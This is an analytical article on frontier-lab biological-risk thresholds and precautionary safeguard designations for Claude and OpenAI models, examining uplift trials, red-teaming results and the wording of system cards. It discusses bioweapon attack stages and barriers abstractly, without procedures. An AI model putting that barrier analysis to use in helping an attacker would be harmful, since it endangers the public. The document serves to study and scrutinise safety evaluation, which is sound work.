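# Do precautionary biological-risk designations confirm the 2023 forecasts of AI uplift?

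## The warnings, the thresholds and the dispute

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test whether their most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models learn biology from scientific papers, books and online discussions, and much of that knowledge is as useful to an attacker as to a doctor. By July 2025, every leading developer with a published safety framework had included biological risk in it, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

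In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to the United States Senate in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack unless suitable safeguards were in place (Amodei, 2023). In 2025 Anthropic and then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each placed a new model under stricter biological safeguards, and each said it had not established that its model had the dangerous ability. These decisions were precautionary designations, in which a developer applies safeguards without having found that the model needs them.

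Some people read the two designations as confirming the warning. Others answer that "not ruled out" is far from "shown", and that no attack followed. Both sides can cite Anthropic. In its 2025 essay, it wrote that frontier models were "showing clearer warning signs of contributing to biorisk". Five months later, explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the tests it can run quickly don't support a strong argument that the risk is either low or high.

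### What uplift measures

The dispute centers on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. The comparison matters because anyone who wants to misuse biology today already has search engines, textbooks and published papers. A model that repeats what those contain changes little, even if its answers look alarming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt a laboratory task using the internet and 10 succeed. Another 100 are also allowed to use a model, and 14 succeed. The uplift is 4 percentage points, or a 40% relative increase. If the comparison group had worked without any help, perhaps nobody in it would have succeeded. All 14 successes would then seem to be due to the model, even though about 10 of those people would have succeeded with the internet alone.

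An uplift trial compares people who use a model with a control group who do not. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The trials measure how much the model could help a person if it had no safeguards, which is a suitable test of its capability but not of the danger it poses.

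"Ordinary resources" also change over time. By 2026 they include free chatbots and AI-written search results, so the baseline contains some of the help being studied. Developers deal with this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares one of its thresholds with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline can decide whether the measured effect is large or small. If each of five generations of models adds a little to the one before, a trial that gives its control group last year's chatbot would show a small effect every time, even though the five together may add a great deal to what a person could do in 2021.

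Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A specialist may save time by consulting one without becoming able to do anything new. The 2025 designations concern novices, people with basic technical training but no specialist training in the relevant biology. Novices far outnumber specialists, so help that works for them would add the most potential attackers.

### What an attack requires

A biological attack requires someone who intends it and persists through failures. That person also needs knowledge of what to make and how, the hands-on skill to do the work, materials, equipment, and a way to release the product so that it harms people. OpenAI divides the process into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests its models for useful information on each.

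Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge as well as facts. Biologists use the term for things like the ability to tell when a reaction has gone far enough, or a step that everyone in the group knows but nobody wrote down. If novices cannot get past that barrier, a model that supplies only facts does not help them. Anthropic agrees that it would worry less in that case. But it argues that a model, unlike a website, can sort reliable information from unreliable, put some unwritten know-how into words, and respond while the user is stuck. It also believes that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies have already weakened the materials barrier, which once protected the public by accident.

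A little arithmetic shows why help with one component need not produce an attack. Let *N* be the number of people who seriously attempt one in a year, and let the other letters stand for the chance of clearing each barrier, given success at the ones before it: *k* for knowledge, *s* for skill, *m* for materials and equipment, *r* for production and release. The expected number of attacks in a year is then

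*N* × *k* × *s* × *m* × *r*.

With made-up values of 20 people and chances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.004 attacks a year, or one in 250 years. If a model raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the risk rises fivefold to 0.02, or one attack in 50 years, even though almost every attempt still fails.

The same formula gives a higher risk if a model helps at several points. Doubling *s* as well would bring the figure to one attack in 25 years. But if *s* is practically zero for novices, no improvement in *k* makes any difference. Much of the disagreement over AI and biology is therefore about which barrier most limits attackers, and whether a model lowers that barrier or only those that were already easy to overcome.

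### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A developer's safety policy is a published document that sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei's testimony. The policy follows what Anthropic describes as an "if-then" principle, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A determination is a developer's finding that a model has or has not reached the threshold.

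When Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it explained that its policy requires them either when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. This rule dates from October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that a model is safely below the threshold. Doubt about that distance is therefore enough to require the safeguards, and the company may also apply them before it is sure they are required.

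The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards cover deployment and security. For deployment, separate programs called classifiers screen users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of material related to weapons. For security, more than 100 controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the classifiers.

OpenAI's procedure has more steps. Before release, the company runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as expert probing or laboratory work. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.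 OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The company begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

Each company has one biological and chemical threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In 2026, Anthropic called its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

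| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the help makes possible | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Put safeguards against misuse in place before release, and strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
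| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon, work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | Extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |

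The companies are concerned with slightly different levels of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For CB-2, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19.

None of these thresholds gives a number for how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the High threshold because it could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two careful people could therefore look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model meets the threshold. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" allows the same disagreement.

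The policies are also voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July 2026. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone comparing a 2025 designation with a 2026 determination has to check that the thresholds are the same.

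### Four claims

People who argue about the designations tend to conflate four claims: that a model scores well on biology tests, that it gives a novice real uplift, that the risk of an attack has risen, and that an attack has occurred. Each can be true even if the next is false.

A test score measures only the model's performance. The person who writes the test knows which questions matter and words them clearly, but a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may understand a correct one and still carry out the work badly. The novice might also find the same answer on the internet. High scores are therefore a reason to look for uplift, but finding it requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't. The choice of task also limits what a trial can show. Anthropic calls its trials of written planning "imperfect proxies", since a written plan leaves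 out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Even uplift demonstrated in a laboratory would not show that the world has become more dangerous. Trials test models without the safeguards used in the public release, so a model can give large uplift in an experiment yet add very little risk once released, if the safeguards work. But a developer's safeguards cover only its own models, and Amodei told the Senate that bad actors might build their own system, steal one, or adapt an openly available model. Risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, which no test of a model can measure.

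Finally, an attack is rare even when the risk of one has grown, as the invented figures above illustrate. Safety policies apply before any attack happens. OpenAI notes in its framework that a new kind of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

Separating the claims makes it easier to see that the two camps are arguing about different ones. The companies' thresholds for novices concern uplift, but the quick tests that inform a decision mostly measure scores. "No attack followed" concerns the last claim. Someone who says it may be entirely right without having addressed whether a novice with a model can do more than a novice with a search engine.

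### Chronology

- **25 July 2023.** Amodei testifies before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **22 May 2025.** Anthropic announces ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, on the date given by Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It releases a less capable sibling, Claude Sonnet 4, under the Anthropic standard one level lower.
- **July 2025.** OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI treats it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it meets the threshold.
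- **April 2026.** Anthropic assesses a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, against CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the assessment, the company judged that the model had likely crossed CB-1. That is closer to a determination than anything either company declared in 2025.

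## What developers declared when they could not rule a capability out

After testing a model against a capability threshold, a developer may have good evidence that the model falls short, which rules the capability out, or that it reaches the threshold, which establishes the capability. Often the developer has neither, and the capability is "not ruled out". Precautionary designations apply to this third case.

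Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, although no such scale exists for help with biological weapons. The threshold is *T*, and the developer's tests place a model between a low estimate *L* and a high estimate *U*. The developer has ruled the capability out if *U* < *T* and has established it if *L* ≥ *T*. In every other case, *T* falls between the two estimates and the capability is not ruled out. If the threshold is 100, a model that tests place between 90 and 110 is near it. Poor tests might place another model between 10 and 110, so that model could be almost anywhere below the threshold. The developer would describe the capability as "not ruled out" for both models.

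Anthropic widened the category further by requiring a model to be *sufficiently far* below the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the company explained that it wanted headroom because someone might improve a model in the months after testing, either by stealing it or through the company's own customisation tools. If the headroom is *h*, the company needed *U* + *h* < *T*. With a headroom of 10, a model that tests place between 85 and 95 would fail, even though that whole range is below the threshold. Anthropic conceded that such later improvements are very difficult to estimate, so in practice *h* was a matter of judgment.

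To show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic had to meet four conditions. It had to map the most likely and consequential ways of misusing the model, and argue that it had left out none that carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally whether further training and better techniques would raise the model's test scores before the next round of tests. A dangerous model would fail the second and third conditions, but even a harmless one could fail the first if the company had not thought hard enough about how people might misuse it.

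Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not meet the conditions. That meant raising the safeguards to ASL-3 and testing the model against the next threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision on Claude Opus 4 to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had found that model far enough below the threshold to release under its baseline safeguards, ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put its next top model under stricter safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have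 the protections ready before it might need them and to start improving them early.

So Anthropic had already decided part of the matter before the Opus 4 results gave it the kind of reason its policy called for. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

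Anthropic's public announcement describes this position in two slightly different ways. In its opening lines, which Ho and Berg quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Anthropic called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional" and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Further down, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the safeguards. "Not possible" sounds like a limit on what tests can do, but Anthropic evidently meant that its assessment was unfinished, since it promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

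Ruling out the capability could have let Anthropic return the model to ASL-2, but confirming it would have changed almost nothing because the safeguards were already in place. Anthropic also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

On the same day, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4 and for ASL-3 safeguards on the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. ASL-4 corresponded to a higher chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold, CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program with expert teams. Anthropic had not yet published what the ASL-4 safeguards would contain, so an outsider could check this ruling only against the description of the ability. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but according to Anthropic it "did not approach" the level of concern. Because Anthropic could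 rule the capability out for one model but not for another tested at the same time, failing to rule it out was not automatic for every new model.

Anthropic was also somewhat inconsistent about what it was trying to rule out. Its policy defined the threshold behind ASL-3, called CBRN-3, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background "create/obtain *and* deploy" CBRN weapons, but a footnote in the activation report says "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying" them (italics added). Under the footnote's wording, a model would meet the threshold by significantly helping with just one stage, rather than all the way to an attack. The report's main text uses "and", as the policy does.

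Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to Perrigo of TIME magazine in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He worried that the model could help a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan said, but the company felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He also said that Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models had in internal tests, and that the company's modeling suggested it "might be possible" for someone to try to synthesize something like COVID.

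Kaplan's version is stronger than the written one. "Close enough" describes where the model stands, whereas the policy required the safeguards whenever the company could not show a safe distance. A footnote in the policy covers models that are "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but still impossible to rule out. If Kaplan was right, Opus 4 was the model between 90 and 110, but the formal designation fits the one between 10 and 110 equally well.

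Some of the commentary did not distinguish between demonstrating a capability and being unable to rule it out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, reported that evaluators "found it may be able to assist novices", which words a doubt as a finding. A week later, a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called Opus 4 the first model "to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons". The evidence it offered in the next sentence was that Anthropic could not rule the capability out, which does not show that the model had demonstrated it.

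Anthropic kept to the weaker claim later in 2025, when it again called the decision precautionary and said that it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI announced its own designation in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), the document it published with the new model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

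The word "definitive" means a company could truthfully write that sentence with no evidence at all or with a lot of suggestive evidence. OpenAI's explanation narrows the possibilities somewhat. The company wrote that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was a small improvement on them. OpenAI believed that recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together carry a model across the threshold.

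OpenAI's argument differed from Anthropic's, which rested on a rule about proof that Anthropic could not meet. OpenAI's problem was that danger could build up gradually across models. If the company asked only whether each new model was much more dangerous than the last, the answer could be no every time, and it would never act. Choosing a point at which to act was a reasonable way to run a safety policy, but it means that the date of the designation was partly a choice. OpenAI could have defended making the designation one model earlier or later on much the same grounds.

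The designation covers both chemistry and biology but is based mainly on biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, prioritizes testing for them, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

OpenAI was more definite elsewhere in the card. It reported that the model's cybersecurity results were below its High threshold, and it did not mention treating the model as if it had reached that threshold. It also asked outside specialists to test whether the model, without its safeguards, could help design new biological threats, which is relevant to the higher Critical threshold. The specialists rated none of their sessions as reaching that level. OpenAI was thus willing to say "below" when it thought its evidence supported this, but it did not say so about help to novices in biology.

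Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same designation to gpt-5-thinking, the part of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. The card introduced the decision with "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated the sentence about definitive evidence, changing only the punctuation. OpenAI extended the precaution to the reasoning model in its new flagship system without having confirmed or withdrawn its suspicion about the agent.

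### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Following Anthropic's designation into 2026 requires knowing whether the company was still asking the same question, and the names make that harder to tell. People often speak of an "ASL-3 threshold", as Anthropic itself has, but the threshold that triggered the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 was CBRN-3.

CB-1, which replaced CBRN-3 in the 2026 system cards, is the same threshold narrowed in two ways. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that reaches CB-1 would therefore also have reached CBRN-3, but a model that could help a novice only with a weapon of limited effect would have reached only CBRN-3.

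The difference is smaller than it looks for biology, because Anthropic was already using the narrower idea in 2025. Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was concentrating on those that could start something like a pandemic, rather than trying to block every weapon that might cause deaths. It is therefore fair to read a 2026 statement about CB-1 as an update on the 2025 designation, though the two may differ somewhat in how severe a weapon they cover.

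The upper threshold changed far more. CBRN-4 covered substantial uplift to a state program, and its examples included "substantially accelerating existing processes". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, CB-2 at first also covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy, in force from 26 May 2026, replaced this with a test of whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own list of versions that the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better.

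Two weeks after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards, for general use. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams in developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. These judgments are consistent under the new text because acceleration is not substitution. Under the 2025 wording, the second judgment would have come much closer to meeting the threshold, depending on how much acceleration counts as substantial. "Not crossed" in June 2026 therefore does not mean the same thing as "ruled out" in May 2025.

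### Treated as, or reached?

The CB-1 status of Anthropic's models in 2026 depends largely on the verb each system card uses. The table gives the wording from the June card for Mythos 5, the July card for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September.

| Model | CB-1: known weapons, people with basic training | CB-2: new weapons, well-resourced teams |
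|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | "We therefore treat" it as having the capability | Not crossed, but a "much less clear" judgment than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | "We treat the model as having" the capability | Not treated as having the capability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Has" the capability in the summary, "may cross" the threshold in the detailed assessment | "Determined" not to cross |

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic explained that it wrote "treat" because it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. The tests were "consistent with" a model that gives specific, actionable information, enough to save even specialists substantial time, and that can combine knowledge from several fields in ways relevant to catastrophic weapons. This wording is cautious, since the same tests may also be consistent with other conclusions. The finding about saving time also concerns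 specialists when the relevant group is beginners, and a tool that saves a specialist time may or may not get a beginner through the work.

Anthropic didn't use this language for every model. It came much closer to ruling the capability out for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model that it also released in June. It considered that model's uplift to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons to be "limited", with some uncertainty.

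The September card's summary is firmer than its detailed assessment. In the summary, Anthropic wrote, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", by which it meant that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. Read alone, that is a determination that would settle the question left open since May 2025. But in the detailed assessment, Anthropic repeated that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. It added that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had "conservatively treated" as having the capability. After reporting the automated tests, it concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1.

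The summary overstates what the card's evidence supports, which is that the capability has not been ruled out for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had only treated the earlier models as having the capability, then the new model being more capable is a reason to treat it the same way, but does not show that it has the capability. The reasons Anthropic gives in the detailed assessment support "may". Anthropic did add that it held its view "with some uncertainty", and an uncertain judgment is still a judgment, but these reasons are not enough to support it.

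The same phrase, "conservatively treated", suggests a less definite position on Claude Mythos Preview than the third-party notes on its April assessment convey.

On CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic has made determinations, all negative in these three cards, though not comfortably. It thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas". It found Mythos 5.1 too weak at producing new ideas, at strategic judgment and at knowing how far to trust its own technical claims, and found that the model made mistakes only someone with considerable expertise would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card points out that most of this case depends on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts try to get dangerous help from the model, rather than on automated tests. The finding therefore depends on the testers' skill, and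 a more skilled group might have obtained more help.

Anthropic evidently had doubts about its determination that Fable 5 did not reach the threshold, because it released the model with classifiers that restricted advanced biology research as well as weapons work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It kept the expanded restrictions for Fable 5.1. These protections were much like those Anthropic plans for models that do reach the threshold. This was not a precautionary designation, because Anthropic had found that the model fell short, but it shows the risk of inferring a developer's view of a model from its safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic put extra safeguards on models that it treated as past one threshold but believed were short of another.

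### When the precaution does not end

A precautionary designation is ordinarily a stopgap. The developer applies the safeguards, finishes its tests, and then either confirms that the model needs them or removes them. The hard case is a developer that releases one model after another under the same safeguards and never reports a finding. Anthropic foresaw this, and its policy footnote about models that are not demonstrably close to a threshold says that this state may last for "a substantial period". More than fifteen months passed between the launch of Opus 4 and the Mythos 5.1 card.

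If a developer cannot rule a capability out for one model, it also cannot rule it out for a second model that is more capable in every relevant way, and it needs no new test to know this. Ten designations in a row may therefore all rest on a single doubt about the first model. A finding that a capability is present would also apply to more capable models, but someone has to make that finding first. A finding that a capability is absent applies to less capable models, and Anthropic has used that argument in another part of its policy, on the automation of research.

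Developers also have little reason to settle whether a model has the capability. Testing takes longest near the threshold, and by the time the company has an answer about one model, it has usually released another. The answer would also rarely change anything. Anthropic acknowledges this in its 2026 cards, saying that when it determines that a model is past a threshold and that its safeguards keep the risk low, it may analyze the crossing in less detail because the question is then "less load-bearing". This is a sensible use of time for keeping risk down, but it means that the party best placed to find out whether the capability exists may not investigate it fully.

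The problem also arises outside biology. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it would write the report whether or not it could rule the capability out.

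A designation remains precautionary until the developer reports a finding that the model, or a weaker one before it, reached the threshold. Keeping the safeguards through many releases does not turn the designation into a determination, because time adds no evidence about the model. A developer may keep them because it has come to believe in the danger, because removing them would look careless, or because it has stopped asking whether the danger is real. Anthropic also used the word "provisional" in May 2025. That word does become less accurate with time, because a decision is provisional only while somebody is still working to replace it.

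## The test results behind the designations

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 mainly with rule-out tests, each of which measures a skill that a model would need to help an attacker but that would not be enough on its own. A poor score is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the capability to help, but a good score doesn't settle whether the model has it. For example, a model that can't work out why a laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to get a novice through one, but a model with that skill might still give bad advice at another step.

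In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic explained that it also uses rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. These are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with people. For these two models, Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests. Opus 4 did too well on them for Anthropic to rule out the ASL-3 threshold, but most of the tests could not show that the model was dangerous.

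### The planning trial

The most direct evidence about novices came from Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, described earlier, which compared people using the internet alone with people who also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic hired 8 to 10 participants for each group through two outside companies, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. Anthropic calls the participants novices in its system card, but the forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the card does not describe their skills or experience.

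The control group scored 25% on average. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided the assisted scores by the control score and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. For the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold. That fits its policy, which required a model to be well below the threshold.

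The trial's small size is another reason for doubt. The system card gives both the control score and the Opus 4 score a margin of 13 percentage points, but its text doesn't explain what the margin means. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the ratio of the Opus 4 group's true score to the control group's could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). If it instead describes how much individual participants differed, the averages are more reliable, and with nine people in each group, one standard error either way gives a ratio of about 2.0 to 3.3. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial was too small to show whether Opus 4's uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard.

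Even a larger trial might not have been able to show significant added risk. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organization Epoch AI in June 2025, pointed out that the 5-fold threshold required a score of 125%, because the control group scored 25%. If the rubric stops at 100%, a group that wrote perfect plans would have reached only 4 times the control score. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. If raw uplift is the assisted score minus the control score, a group would have needed 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided this difference by the assisted score, but perfect plans would then reach only 0.75. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so the 5-fold threshold may make sense on a scale that outsiders can't see. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*,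 called the trial's thresholds "absurd". If the scale ends at 100%, the control group scored so well that the trial could only rule out significant added risk, even though Anthropic generally counts trials with people as rule-in tests.

The scores are also shares of the available marks, not chances of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and a model helps a person get six right instead of three. The score doubles, but neither plan would work. Something like this happened in the trial, where every participant made critical failures. But someone with six correct steps has fewer problems left to solve, and a real attacker could take longer than two days. Anthropic later reported that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's.

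Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It considered written trials much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios, but said it had set a similar uplift threshold for this one to be conservative. A limit of 2.8 times is conservative for an easier task, because a model might exceed it on paper and help much less in a laboratory. For the same reason, a score above the limit would not have shown that the model was dangerous.

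### Red-teaming and automated tests

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from versions of the models with and without safety training. Anthropic set no pass mark but asked them to report whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. They found only modest improvement in Sonnet 4, which they rated about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both new models still made critical errors that would have prevented many actors from succeeding.

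The automated tests gave mixed results. In two long virology tasks, the model had to complete a series of connected steps, from designing a workflow to writing laboratory procedures. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as requiring more testing. Another test compared the models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of human experts.

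| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over the internet | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant |
| Virology task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in |
| Virology task 2 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in |
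| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first virology task, which is above the line at which Anthropic's scheme counts the ASL-3 capability as present. Anthropic said only that the model's results on the two tasks increased its concern. The score is the best of five attempts. In discussing a different test, Anthropic argued that the average is a more faithful measure than the best, because an attacker would not be able to tell which of several answers was correct. If that is also true of the virology task, 0.83 overstates the help that a novice would get. Anthropic did not publish the average or explain why a score above the line did not settle whether the model had the capability.

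Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though both of its scores on the same tasks are in the middle zone and so don't rule the capability out. Anthropic noted that the scores were below its rule-in line, which is a weaker claim than the clearance implies. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept describing Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could also cite the red-teaming and the lower uplift in the planning trial. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, although Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its conclusion.

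On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. It set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions, another level that Stein-Perlman called absurd. A typical expert would presumably beat the expert average on about half the questions, so 17 out of 33 may already be close to expert level. A model could therefore match an expert and still be "well below the threshold of concern".

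Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biological research. The model matched or exceeded the human score on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. Anthropic required human-level results on all four to count the threshold as reached. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer a valid rule-out test, but did not repeat this in the Claude 4 system card.

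Anthropic's concern about Opus 4 therefore came from only some of the results. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic cited the virology tasks, the red-teaming and the model's better use of tools over long tasks. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at carrying a task through several steps or helping a person do so, but it did little or no better at answering separate questions about dangerous knowledge. This pattern is some reason to take the change seriously, because sustained help is closer than isolated facts to what a novice would need.

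The rule-out tests for the higher, ASL-4 threshold worked as intended. On four of six computational biology tasks, all three models scored clearly below the level that Anthropic and its partner had set for ruling the capability out. A biosecurity expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far from the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic still had to qualify some results, because the models could solve some tasks by finding published answers.

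### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies used questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can troubleshoot experiments with viruses. The questions, many of which include an image, depend on practical knowledge that people rarely write down, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, scored 43.8%.

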